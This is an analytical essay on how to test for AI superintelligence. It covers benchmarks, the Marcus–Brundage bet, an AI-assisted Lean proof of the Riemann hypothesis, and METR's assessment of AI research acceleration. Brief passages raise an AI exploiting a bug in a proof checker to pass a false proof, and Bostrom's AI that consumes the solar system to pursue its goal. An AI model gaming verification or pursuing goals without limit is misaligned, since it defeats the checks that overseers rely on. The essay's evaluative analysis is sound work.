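Someone has to choose Chojecki's tasks, and critics can always say that the choice favours people or machines. Hector Zenil and colleagues tried to remove this choice with SuperARC, a test of how well a machine can compress data, meaning how short a program it can find that reproduces the data. King's College London's *New study introduces a test for artificial superintelligence* (2025) describes SuperARC as a check for the foundations that a superintelligence would need.

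A program can print the first hundred square numbers (1, 4, 9, 16 and so on) by storing them all. A much shorter program can multiply each number from 1 to 100 by itself. Both reproduce the list, but only the shorter program's rule also gives the next number, 10,201. This is why Zenil's team treats compression and prediction as two aspects of one ability. They extend the idea to planning, where a machine simulates many possible futures and keeps the ones that best match what it observes.

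Like Legg and Hutter's score, algorithmic probability favours short programs: each extra bit halves a program's probability. The shortest program that reproduces some data is therefore usually the best guess at what produced them. An evaluator can have a computer generate fresh sequences and check an answer by running it, so nobody has to write questions or decide what counts as a clever answer. Fresh sequences also make it harder for a company to train its model on the answers.

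Zenil's team tested versions of GPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok, DeepSeek, Qwen and Meta's models, among others. The models had to predict and generate short sequences and infer the rule behind given data. They mostly got no further than the "print" solution, which repeats the data. Newer versions sometimes did worse than older ones. The team concluded that language models were far from both AGI and superintelligence, and recommended combining machine learning with explicit symbolic rules.

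Those results are from April 2025, so they are weak evidence about the models of December 2026. Gary Marcus took them as support for his view that language models were "not moving towards real intelligence". That view is hard to maintain now that a language model has helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis. A new round of SuperARC might show whether the weakness has gone or whether a machine can do outstanding mathematics despite it.

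A high score on SuperARC would show that a machine is good at finding hidden rules, which is useful in science and elsewhere, but it would not necessarily imply superintelligence. A program built only to find rules in sequences might score very well yet be unable to hold a conversation. Although the mathematical link between compression and prediction applies to every kind of data, a test covers only the data that the evaluator picked. Like Legg and Hutter's score, SuperARC also depends on the choice of programming language, because that choice affects the length of the shortest program. This is most troublesome for short sequences, where a few extra bits can change which program is shortest. Calling a high score superhuman would also require knowing how well people do on the test.

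### Unfamiliar games

François Chollet (2026), an AI researcher, introduced ARC-AGI-3 in March to test how efficiently a machine learns something new, with a human score for comparison. It consists of small turn-based games on a grid of coloured squares, and players have to discover the rules and the goal by trial and error. People could solve every game, while the best AI systems scored below 1 per cent.

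The ARC-AGI-3 score depends on the number of moves. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* that a machine gets 100 per cent if it completes every level at least as efficiently as people seeing the game for the first time. The foundation that runs the test tried the games on about 500 members of the public, not selected for skill at puzzles. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the human standard for each level is the median number of moves among the people who completed it.

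Machines caught up within six months, but their scores depend heavily on what information they keep between moves. In the standard set-up, the model keeps only the notes it writes. In the provider's set-up, it also keeps its hidden reasoning, and software condenses the record when it gets long. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, gives the results that the foundation released on 4 December. They appear below with the September scores for GPT-6 Astra.

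| Model | Standard set-up | Provider's set-up |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | – |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

OpenAI had complained about the standard set-up in July. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a game in which no leading model had got past the first level. GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels with its reasoning preserved.

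ARC Prize defends the standard set-up as the fairest way to compare companies, and thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games that way. For a comparison with people, the provider's set-up seems fairer, because human players can remember their reasoning from one move to the next and anyone who buys the model can use the provider's settings. However, Astra kept compact notes on positions, rules and plans, while the human players had no scratch pad.

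It is harder to decide how to count scores that depend on software people wrote for the test. Zeng and colleagues built a system in which a model writes the rules of each game as a program, checks the program against what happens in the game, and uses it to plan. The system raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games from 13.33 to 95.35 per cent without changing the model, although it also reran games that had gone badly and kept the better result. If much of the improvement comes from the researchers' method, they deserve part of the credit, and a definition that judges the machine alone should give this result less weight than a score achieved with general-purpose settings.

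A machine can score 100 per cent by equalling the median successful player on every level, and it gets no extra credit for doing better. On Morris and colleagues' scale, a perfect score therefore shows only "competent" ability in these games. The number of moves is more informative. In the provider's set-up, GPT-6 Astra used fewer moves than the human standard on 96 per cent of levels, and about half as many on average, so it was clearly better than a typical player. To find out whether it was superhuman, an evaluator would have to compare it with the player who used the fewest moves on each level, preferably from a group that included people who are good at puzzles.

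Even the fastest possible play would show only superhuman skill at learning small games. ARC Prize does not claim that Astra is an AGI, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, which the real world often lacks. The foundation plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, with tasks that require new ideas.

### Questions that experts can already answer

Humanity's Last Exam tests knowledge instead of learning. It has about 2,500 questions at doctoral level or above, across many subjects. Thompson records a score of 74.2 per cent for Claude Fable 5.2 with tools. Li and colleagues reported much lower scores for GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, but these were earlier models working under different conditions, so the gap does not measure progress alone.

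No person could come close to 74 per cent without help, so the machine has greater breadth than any individual. But experts wrote the questions and supplied the answers, so at least one person could answer each question, and a machine that corrected an expert's mistake would lose a mark. A machine with a perfect score would know what those experts already knew between them. That would go some way towards meeting Thompson's definition of superintelligence, but it couldn't show that the machine was better than the experts.

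An exam with an answer key can show superhuman breadth, speed or low cost, but not superhuman accuracy. Showing that requires tasks on which scores can exceed those of the best people, such as forecasting next month's weather or finding a shorter route for delivery vans. An evaluator can score both without knowing the best answer beforehand.

### The ten tasks of Marcus and Brundage

At the end of 2024, Marcus and Miles Brundage made a bet on ten tasks that are closer to real work. Brundage wins if a panel of judges finds that AI could do at least eight of them by the end of 2027. The panel has not yet ruled, so the right-hand column below is an assessment of the evidence as of December 2026.

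| Task | December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Follow a new film, including its twists and jokes, and summarise it accurately | Undecided |
| Answer questions about a new novel that go beyond the literal text | Undecided |
| Write short biographies and obituaries without inventing facts | Undecided |
| Learn almost any new video game within hours and solve original puzzles in it | Probably met |
| Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases | Undecided |
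| Write over 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description or with a non-expert | Undecided |
| Write Pulitzer-calibre books with little or no human help | Not shown |
| Write Oscar-calibre screenplays with little or no human help | Not shown |
| Make Nobel-calibre discoveries with little or no human help | Arguable |
| Turn proofs from the mathematical literature into a form a computer can check | Probably met |

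The best evidence on games is the ARC-AGI-3 scores and OpenAI's report that GPT-5.6 Sol has beaten *Pokémon FireRed*. "Almost any" new game is a broader claim, so a strict judge might want more evidence. On proofs, Thompson lists three OpenAI results from October with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. One of them disproved a conjecture about the difficulty of computing problems that hundreds of papers had relied on. That result is also a candidate for the discovery task, but there is no Nobel prize for mathematics or computer science, so the panel will have to decide what counts as equivalent.

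The code task shows why five entries are undecided. According to Thompson, one engineer used Claude Fable 5.2 to direct more than 1,000 agents for eight days, and they built a working prototype of an operating system from an empty folder. The result is impressive but doesn't settle the task, because the engineer was an expert and a prototype is not bug-free code. The film, novel, biography and legal tasks also depend on reliability. One good legal brief proves little, because the judges would need about 300 in a row without an invented case to be 95 per cent confident that fewer than one in 100 contains one.

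If the judges accepted the two tasks that AI has probably met, the arguable one and all five undecided ones, the total would be eight, and Brundage would win without a prize-worthy book or screenplay. If they rejected any of the eight, he would also need the book or the screenplay. His bet may therefore depend on how many errors the judges will tolerate in work that machines already do quite well.

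"Oscar-calibre" is difficult in another way, because it has no scale. The judges could mix machine-written scripts with unproduced scripts by nominated writers and ask experienced readers to rank them, without telling them which is which. This would show whether the readers think the machine's scripts are as good, which is probably the closest anyone can get to testing for Oscar calibre.

Live Science describes the list as a test for AGI, with the best human experts as the standard. Passing all ten tasks would show that a machine equals those experts in several demanding professions and can follow a film as well as an ordinary viewer, but not that it outperforms the experts. None of the tasks involves treating a patient, designing a bridge or negotiating a contract.

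### Thompson's checklist

Thompson began his 50-item checklist in November 2024. Twenty-one items concern discovery and simulation, such as a major new mathematical proof or a new element in the periodic table. Eleven concern government and the economy, including an AI-run company worth a trillion dollars. The other 18 concern the physical world, from a million humanoid robots in workplaces to faster-than-light travel. He marks each item as not achieved, partially achieved or achieved, and keeps a dated log of the evidence.

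The list fits his own definition poorly. A machine with the abilities of an expert in every field could not travel faster than light, since no expert knows how and present physics rules it out. Other items depend on political choices. A country might refuse to ban human drivers or pay everyone a basic income, no matter how capable its machines were.

The scoring is also loose, and Thompson does it himself. In October 2026 an AI agent operated on a mouse's brain while a vet approved each irreversible step, and he logged this as partial progress towards 100 million fully autonomous operations. He counted the discovery of flaws in German regulations towards the first country governed mainly by AI. When a software engineer used Claude to find a possible planet 218 light-years away, Thompson listed this under colonising another planet.

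In November Thompson logged a Maya site in Mexico as a new discovery by 48 AI agents. The agents had missed a 2025 paper in which other researchers had already mapped the site. Thompson rightly withdrew the entry and explained why, but a second scorer might have caught the mistake before he published it.

The log is useful as a collection of recent achievements. To turn it into a test, Thompson would have to write down what each item requires before looking at the evidence, drop the items that depend on laws or physics, and ask several people to score the rest separately. If two scorers disagreed about whether a mouse counts towards 100 million operations, readers would know that the item was too vague.

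## The Riemann hypothesis and other problems named in advance

An exam with an answer key can't show that a machine is better than the experts who wrote the answers, and a checklist like Thompson's leaves too much to the scorer's judgment. A famous unsolved problem avoids both faults. Nobody has the answer, so a machine that finds it has done something no expert has done. If anyone can check the answer, the scorer has little discretion. The people who tried and failed also serve as a comparison group, so the evaluator doesn't have to recruit one.

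Solving an open problem is much better evidence of a model's general strength if outsiders chose the problem in advance. Suppose a company gives its model 1,000 open problems and the model solves ten. The company will announce those ten, which may be problems that happened to suit machines or that few people had tried. If an outsider had picked one of the 1,000 at random beforehand, the model would have had only a 1 per cent chance of solving it.

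### What people had said about the hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis had been the most famous open problem in mathematics for generations. David Hilbert said that if he woke after sleeping for a thousand years, he would first ask whether anyone had proved it. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson repeats the remark in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Aaronson, 2026).

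After the proof, the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky called the Riemann hypothesis the one mathematical result that people had named in advance as "the obvious coal mine canary for dangerously advanced AI". *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes his post in full. People writing about AI had certainly mentioned the problem before. In his 2014 book, Bostrom imagined an AI that is asked to prove the hypothesis and turns the solar system into computing material to do it (Williams, 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*). At a seminar in September 2025, somebody asked the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström whether a human or an AI would settle it, and he said AI was more likely (Häggström, 2026, *On creativity, the Riemann hypothesis, powers of two and the death machine*).

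Neither example goes as far as Yudkowsky's claim. Bostrom's story is a warning about a very capable machine that pursues a harmless-sounding goal without limit, and the proof is only that goal. Häggström was only predicting who would solve the problem. Both took the problem to be extremely hard, but neither said what a machine's proof would imply about the machine, which people argued about later.

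### What the hypothesis states

Prime numbers, which are divisible only by 1 and themselves, become rarer as numbers get larger. Near a number x, roughly one number in ln x is prime, where ln is the natural logarithm. Near a million, that is about one in 14. Adding up these chances for every number up to a million gives a prediction of about 78,627 primes. The true count is 78,498, which is 129 fewer than predicted.

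Mathematicians have known since 1896 that the prediction's percentage error shrinks toward zero as the range grows, but the absolute error could still grow very large. In Aaronson's version, the Riemann hypothesis states that the absolute error never grows much faster than the square root of the range, which is 1,000 for a range of a million. If it is true, the primes are about as irregular as chance would make them.

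In 1859, Bernhard Riemann studied the zeta function, which encodes the primes and equals zero at infinitely many points in the complex plane. He thought it very likely that all of these zeros, except for one well-understood family, lie on a single vertical line. The further a zero lies from that line, the larger the error in the estimated count of primes can be. According to *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* (Maier, 2026), thousands of published results assume that the Riemann hypothesis is true.

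### From a failed attempt to a checked proof

In August 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude had failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis but had found a partial result about the zeros of the zeta function. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* judged the hypothesis "no closer to being solved than it was a week ago". By mid-November AI had proved a weaker version, in which no zero is more than 3/8 away from the critical line. This limits the error in estimating the number of primes up to n to roughly n^(7/8), compared with n^(1/2) under the full hypothesis. Aaronson thinks the weaker version already had most of the full one's consequences for number theory. If so, anyone who used the full hypothesis as a pass-or-fail test for superintelligence would have recorded a fail even though AI had already achieved much of what mathematicians wanted from it.

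Alpöge released the full proof on 20 November as about 17 million lines of Lean code, with no comments or explanatory paper. The proof also covers a generalised version of the hypothesis, which concerns primes in evenly spaced sequences such as 3, 7, 11, 15.

No person could read so much code, so mathematicians checked it by machine. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) expressed "full confidence" in the proof and listed the checks behind it. Each check rules out a different error. A valid proof might prove the wrong statement, but this one uses a statement that experts had already vetted for Mathlib, Lean's shared library. The code might redefine a term to make the theorem trivial, but two independent programs confirmed that the theorem was identical to Mathlib's version. Dozens of people compiled the code and reported no errors.

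The remaining danger was a bug in Lean itself. Past bugs have allowed proofs that 0 = 1, and Aaronson thinks a sufficiently motivated AI could exploit one to prove something false. The volunteers therefore ran several checkers written by different people in different programming languages, which are unlikely to share a bug. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) reports that one of them accepted the whole proof in under 28 minutes. Two others come with a mathematical proof that they cannot accept a false proof.

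Alpöge had written that an explanation in ordinary prose ran to more than 250,000 pages, and several commentators cited this as a sign that the proof was ugly. Imperatrice (2026) reports in *« C'était une blague »* that Alpöge later apologised and said the number was a joke. He admitted that the code is full of rubbish, but the proof is unaffected.

Hardly anyone expected it so soon. A week earlier, forecasters on Metaculus had put it around 2035, and as recently as July they had put it in the 2040s. Mowshowitz points out that many of them don't update their numbers continuously, so their real expectation was probably somewhat earlier than 2035. The mathematician Terence Tao had recently guessed 2050. Williams adds that superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of prediction, gave a 10 per cent chance that another of the Millennium problems would be solved by the end of the year.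 The Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars for each of these seven problems, which include the Riemann hypothesis.

An error of nine years is good evidence that AI is improving faster than forecasters assumed, and a reason to distrust their other dates. But a surprise depends on what people expected as well as on what the machine can do. A machine that was superhuman at number theory and useless at everything else would have surprised forecasters just as much.

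### What Alpöge supplied and what Claude supplied

*Re* (Borretti, 2026) quotes Alpöge's account of how, as a student, he secretly planned to work on the problem decades later and tried to learn every tool it might need. In recent months he and Claude worked together on many things. He steered their work towards combining two ideas that already worked in a "toy setting", a simplified version of the problem, and found the corresponding full-scale situation. From there, he writes, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

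He gives one example, based on a method the mathematician Sergei Stepanov used on a related problem. A polynomial can have the same root several times. For example, (x − 1)³ has the root 1 three times. A polynomial of degree 1,000 has at most 1,000 roots counted this way, so at most 20 numbers can each be a root 50 times. Stepanov used repeated roots to count the solutions of equations in finite number systems, where an analogue of the Riemann hypothesis holds. Ordinary whole numbers have no obvious equivalent of a repeated root. Alpöge compares looking for one to differentiating a whole number.

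The toy setting led the pair to imitate repeated roots with a chain of theta lifts, operations that turn a function with one kind of symmetry into a function with another. Claude proposed using about √X lifts to handle primes up to X, or 1,000 lifts for primes up to a million. Alpöge expected this one line to make other mathematicians "fall out of their chairs", and says there were tens of such moments. Maier credits the chain itself to Claude, while Alpöge writes that the toy setting "led us" to it, so even Alpöge, who was there, may find it hard to divide the credit. According to Maier, Alpöge says openly that he has not yet mastered large parts of the argument.

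Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, concludes that current AI could not have found the proof by itself, because it needed months of guidance from an exceptional mathematician. Claude's failure in August partly supports this. However, the model may have improved by November, and Alpöge's own timeline begins with a relevant result that OpenAI announced on 6 October, which Claude did not have in August. To find out whether Alpöge was necessary, Anthropic would have to run the November model without him, using the same published results and computing budget.

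If the superintelligent system includes people, there is no need to divide the credit between Alpöge and Claude, because together they did what no earlier person or group had done. This is what Weston and Foerster mean by co-superintelligence. The pair still don't meet the stricter rule that the system must far exceed any earlier organisation across nearly all fields, since a proof in number theory is one result in one field.

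Definitions based on the machine alone differ on whether a result achieved with human help counts. Morris and colleagues grade autonomy separately from ability, so they could credit Claude with outstanding mathematics even though a person steered it. *Keep the Future Human* requires a machine to work without help or oversight, so the proof doesn't count under its definition. The obsolescence test remains undecided. Claude clearly augmented Alpöge, who had not proved the hypothesis without it, but nobody can calculate synergy without a score for Claude alone.

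The DeepMind definition requires a machine to outdo tens of thousands of experts who spend ten years on a problem with the technology of 2010. For most tasks we can only imagine how those experts would do, but for the Riemann hypothesis we have rough evidence, because mathematicians had the decade from 2010 to 2020 and did not prove it. The evidence is rough because they were never a coordinated team of that size, and many able people probably avoided a problem that had defeated everyone else.

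One person working alone and without AI may have come close to a proof. On the day of Alpöge's announcement, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted a 940-page draft proof by Alessandro Masullo. Within about eight hours, readers using AI models had reported problems in it (Torres 2026, *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*). If Masullo can repair the draft, he will have shown that a single human could prove the hypothesis, and Alpöge's proof will be weaker evidence that Claude exceeds the best people.

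### The other proofs of 2026

People contributed very different amounts to the year's other results. In August, Claude translated a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into Lean in about eleven days, according to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*. The work was impressively careful and sustained, but mathematicians had already proved the theorem in the 1990s.

Another Millennium problem asks whether a smooth fluid flow governed by the Navier–Stokes equations can reach infinite speed in a finite time. OpenAI announced on 8 September that its AI had solved it. De Toffoli and Duede (2026), in *After Math*, describe the debate that followed over how much credit belonged to people. Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, had been working on a rival proof and released results on related equations at the same time. Tao (2026) noted that their arguments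 contained significant AI input, that the two had spent weeks reworking them, and that their approach came from earlier work by Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa.

Their September results allowed an outside force to push on the fluid. On 20 November they removed the force, which made their Navier–Stokes result stronger than OpenAI's. In *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Tao (2026) ranked that day's three proofs by how well people understood them. The proof for the simpler Euler equations came first because it was readable. The Navier–Stokes proof had a clear strategy but still needed to be written up properly, and the Riemann proof came last.

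People seem to have contributed least to the hundreds of results that OpenAI released in October. Torres cites *Quanta Magazine*, which contrasted Alpöge's months of guided work with these results, most of which came from a single prompt. They are therefore better evidence of what a machine can do alone than the Riemann proof is, although each is less impressive. But OpenAI chose which results to release, so a reader also needs to know how many problems its models tried and failed to solve. The Riemann hypothesis avoids this selection problem because outsiders had singled it out long before, but a person helped throughout the work on its proof.

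### What the proof implies about other fields

Yudkowsky expects the methods behind the proof to make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test", including improving AI. He compares the proof to a private company announcing that it has enriched a million tons of uranium to 15 per cent. That is below weapons grade, but the same process could soon reach it. He also argues that people could dismiss earlier AI proofs by saying the problems, though famous, happened to be easy for machines, but that they can no longer say this.

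He is right about the excuse, at least within mathematics. How far the methods extend depends on how quickly and cheaply results can be tested. One checker went through the whole Riemann proof in less than half an hour and gave a definite answer. Much programming is nearly as easy to test, so we should expect further advances there. An idea for training a better model may need weeks of expensive computing before anyone knows whether it works, and a higher benchmark score can be misleading. A new drug takes years of trials. A machine that learns by making many attempts and checking each one learns much more slowly when the checks are slow. Yudkowsky's argument is therefore strongest for the parts of AI research where a small, quick experiment predicts the result of a large one. Wang thinks experimentation is one of the things still holding the models back.

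Marcus compares the proof with Deep Blue's victory over Kasparov, which he calls an amazing use of brute force that "didn't generalize to all that much else". He points out that Alpöge and Claude relied on Lean and on Mathlib, more than two million lines of formal mathematics that hundreds or perhaps thousands of people had written over several years. Biology, business and robotics have nothing similar. Williams likewise thinks AI might be able to solve the hardest mathematical problems yet struggle to plan a wedding.

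The point about Mathlib is good because it identifies something that mathematics has and other fields lack. The comparison with Deep Blue is less convincing, because Deep Blue could only play chess, whereas Claude models also write software and learn unfamiliar games. "Brute force" doesn't fit Alpöge's account either, since he describes being astonished by particular ideas. Marcus also counted the proof's 250,000 pages against it, but Alpöge said the next day that the number was a joke.

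If Yudkowsky is right, similar breakthroughs should soon follow in other fields with quick and reliable tests, such as chip design. If Marcus is right, they will mostly stay within mathematics and programming. Both would expect slower progress in medicine, so we could not use a lack of new drugs in 2027 to decide between them.

The philosophers Silvia De Toffoli and Eamon Duede question the achievement in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*. They argue that for most of history, a mathematician had to understand why a theorem was true to prove it. A reader could then follow the reasoning and be convinced without taking anyone's word for it. A proof that only a computer can follow makes the theorem certain but does not give people this understanding. De Toffoli and Duede want "proof" to mean something people can share and learn from.

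This is a persuasive account of what mathematicians want. Aaronson also thinks they will be satisfied only when they can reconstruct the ideas for themselves, which he expects to take years. But "empty" is too strong, because once the Riemann hypothesis is proved, the thousands of results that assumed it are proved too, even if nobody understands why the hypothesis is true.

A lack of human understanding also doesn't show that a machine is less capable. Bostrom's quality superintelligence would produce ideas that no number of people could work out, so its proofs might well be hard to follow. But an unreadable proof isn't a sign of depth, since seventeen million lines of badly organised code would baffle anyone even if the idea were simple. Alpöge expects other mathematicians to simplify the argument massively. A better test would be to ask the machine to explain the proof to number theorists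 and see whether they could then use the method on a new problem. Explaining is part of what good mathematicians do, and a definition that requires breadth should count it.

### Choosing better landmarks

Whoever chooses the next landmark problem should publish its exact statement before anyone knows whether machines can solve it. The Riemann hypothesis met this standard because its formal statement was already in Mathlib, so nobody could adjust it to fit the proof. A famous problem also attracts money and talent, so a company that solves one should report how many attempts it made and what they cost.

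The landmark also needs a rule about human help. Metaculus' *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024) concerns a Millennium problem and requires the AI to work independently and the proof to appear in a peer-reviewed journal. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Tetlock and Karger, 2025), the typical expert gave a 60 per cent chance that AI would "solve or substantially assist in solving" a Millennium problem by 2040. Alpöge's proof satisfies the panel's wording but not Metaculus'. An organiser could set three levels of help: the machine receives only the problem and the published literature, people may answer its questions but not suggest ideas, or people may help freely. The organiser could then check which level applied from a complete log of the conversation.

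Naming several landmark problems in mathematics is not much better than naming one, because the same method may solve them all. An organiser could add the problem of finding a material that conducts electricity without resistance at room temperature and normal pressure, since other laboratories could make a sample and measure it. Another option is deciphering Linear A, a script of Minoan Crete, since scholars could test a proposed reading on tablets they had kept from the machine. Neither problem has a tool like Lean to check each step, so success in both would be good evidence against the view that AI excels only where a computer can check its work.

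The organiser should also say in advance what each outcome would mean. Häggström describes a colleague who argued, within a week of the Riemann proof, that AI lacks real creativity because it has never come up with a question as good as the Riemann hypothesis. Häggström replies that mathematical problems take years to become famous, and the best models have done research-level mathematics for less than a year. The colleague's standard would be a poor landmark because even a brilliant machine could not have met it yet.

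A machine's failure to solve a problem can be very weak evidence against its being superintelligent if the problem is too hard. Suppose we start out 50 per cent confident that some machine is superintelligent, and compare two landmark problems with a fixed deadline, using invented chances of success.

| Landmark | Chance that a superintelligence succeeds | Chance that a lesser machine succeeds | Belief after success | Belief after failure |
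|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 90% | 30% | 75% | 12.5% |
| Possibly beyond anyone | 20% | 1% | 95% | 45% |

After success on the hard landmark, for example, the belief is 0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.3), or 75 per cent. Success on the nearly impossible one is more convincing, but failure barely changes the belief, because a superintelligence would probably have failed too. Aaronson's candidate for the next great landmark is P versus NP, the question of whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose answers it can quickly check. It probably belongs in the bottom row. To learn from a failure, an organiser also needs some easier problems that a superintelligence would almost certainly solve in time.

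## Signs in AI research and in the economy

People might notice a superintelligence without testing it. Its owners would presumably put it to work, and if Good was right about an intelligence explosion, AI research should speed up first, followed by faster growth in the rest of the economy. These signs are less artificial than a test, but other factors can also speed up research or growth, or hide the effects of machine intelligence.

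### Three ways to track automated research

The share of a company's work that AI does without people is the easiest thing for the company to count, and also the easiest to inflate. Suppose engineers make 100 changes a month to a company's code, and AI then adds 900 small changes a month that nobody would have bothered to make before. The AI's share rises from zero to 90 per cent, although the engineers do as much as ever and the new changes may be worth little.

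A more useful measure is how much faster methods improve while computing power stays the same. Models get better partly because companies buy more chips and partly because researchers find better methods, and AI research assistants mainly affect the methods. The ideal test would be to run two identical laboratories for a year, one of them without AI, but no company will do that, so many ask their staff how much faster AI makes them. METR (2026), a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, reviewed one such survey in Anthropic's risk report of February 2026 and considered it weak evidence because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing. In an earlier METR trial, experienced programmers believed AI had made them about 20 per cent faster when it had made them about 20 per cent slower.

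Companies and outside researchers also track a capability index, which combines scores from many benchmarks into one number and so measures results instead of opinions. Epoch AI, a research group that publishes such an index, fitted different curves to four measures of AI capability and tested how well each curve predicted data it had not been fitted to. Three of the measures had accelerated, apparently because companies had introduced reasoning models. People can also invent better methods, so an accelerating index doesn't show that AI is doing the research.

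An index that rises steadily can also mislead. For example, an index might rise by 10 points a year, 6 from additional chips and 4 from better methods. If AI doubles the progress in methods, the index rises by 14 points. But if the contribution from chips halves in the same year, the index rises by only 11 points, and a reader would hardly notice that progress in methods had doubled.

### Google DeepMind's findings

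Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), published in October, found no significant acceleration of Google DeepMind's AI research and development from end to end, though some parts of the work were becoming automated while people remained involved. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026) reports that AI wrote most of the company's production code, but about 88 per cent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. It also reports that the company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and that its new model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend. Google DeepMind attributed the higher score to more computing power and organisational investment.

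The company's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, has since given AI more of the credit. On 25 November, *Deepmind* (Schock, 2026) reported that he had said in a company podcast that recursive self-improvement was still some way off, but that agents already controlled part of the company's computing power and used it to plan and evaluate experiments for the next Gemini model. Four days later, the *Financial Times* published an interview in which he called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities, according to *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (The News International, 2026). *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (Faisal, 2026) adds that he did not claim that the process runs by itself.

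These remarks are less contradictory than they look, because in the podcast Kavukcuoglu probably meant a process that needs no people, while in the interview he meant AI helping researchers to design, train and debug its successors. The interview is harder to reconcile with October's finding of no significant acceleration. He connected self-improvement with a faster release schedule, and Google released four Gemini 4 models between 13 October and 18 November. But the four offer different trade-offs between speed and depth, and a company can release several versions of one advance. The next figures for the internal index will be better evidence. If AI has become a major factor, the index should rise faster than increased computing power would explain.

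### What the 88 per cent implies

Research can go much faster even while people are involved in 88 per cent of the changes, if those changes take less time. Suppose a project consists of 100 changes, made one after another, each of which used to take a day. If 12 of them now take no time and the other 88 still take a day each, the project takes 88 days, and the speed-up is 100 ÷ 88, or 1.14. If AI also speeds up those 88 changes threefold, the project takes 29.3 days and the speed-up is 3.4.

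The last column of the table includes the rest of a researcher's job, on the assumption that coding took half of the original time and that the other work, such as waiting for experiments to finish, takes as long as before.

| Speed of the 88 changes | Days for all 100 changes | Speed-up of coding | Speed-up of the whole job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 88 | 1.14 | 1.06 |
| 1.5 times as fast | 58.7 | 1.70 | 1.26 |
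| 3 times as fast | 29.3 | 3.41 | 1.55 |
| 10 times as fast | 8.8 | 11.4 | 1.84 |

Even infinitely fast coding could not raise the last column above 2. Making AI research ten times as fast therefore also requires faster experiments or ways to learn as much from fewer of them.

Assuming that all changes are the same size probably overstates the speed-up, because the changes that AI makes alone are probably smaller than average. If those 12 changes made up only 4 per cent of the work, removing them would give a speed-up of 1.04. Assuming that changes happen one after another understates the speed-up, because an engineer can oversee several agents at once. Suppose a change used to take an engineer ten hours, and now takes an agent ten hours but needs only one hour of the engineer's attention. No single change arrives sooner, but the engineer can look after ten at once. A company could therefore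 report human involvement in 88 per cent of its changes whether its research had barely sped up or was several times as fast.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

Anthropic's research seems to have accelerated. METR staff, equal to about two and a half full-time people, worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October 2026, interviewing about 15 employees and studying internal data on benchmarks, computing power and staffing. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. METR would not have been surprised if the true multiple were closer to 1.3 or 3.

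Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from every developer, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR suggested that either the index had underrated Anthropic's earlier models or other companies tune their models more closely to the benchmarks.

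The estimate also depends on models that the public cannot use. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) points out that someone who saw only the released models could argue that Claude Mythos brought a single jump and that progress otherwise continued at its old rate. The unreleased models make that argument hard to defend. Outsiders who watch for superintelligence by following product launches may therefore be months behind.

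METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 per cent of the current acceleration, but called this judgement substantially uncertain. If the pace has doubled, AI alone would have raised it to 1.8 times its earlier level. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the change, though it thought other factors had played a larger part in late 2025.

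Readers have to take some of this on trust, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other developers, which is plausible, but an earlier case shows how a summary can leave out important information. In August Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the central estimate in the private version was just below 2, and that Anthropic added there that the true figure might plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. Nobody can measure research speed precisely enough to distinguish 1.97 from 2, so "about twice as fast" would have been more informative. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic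 that its July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but says they might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.

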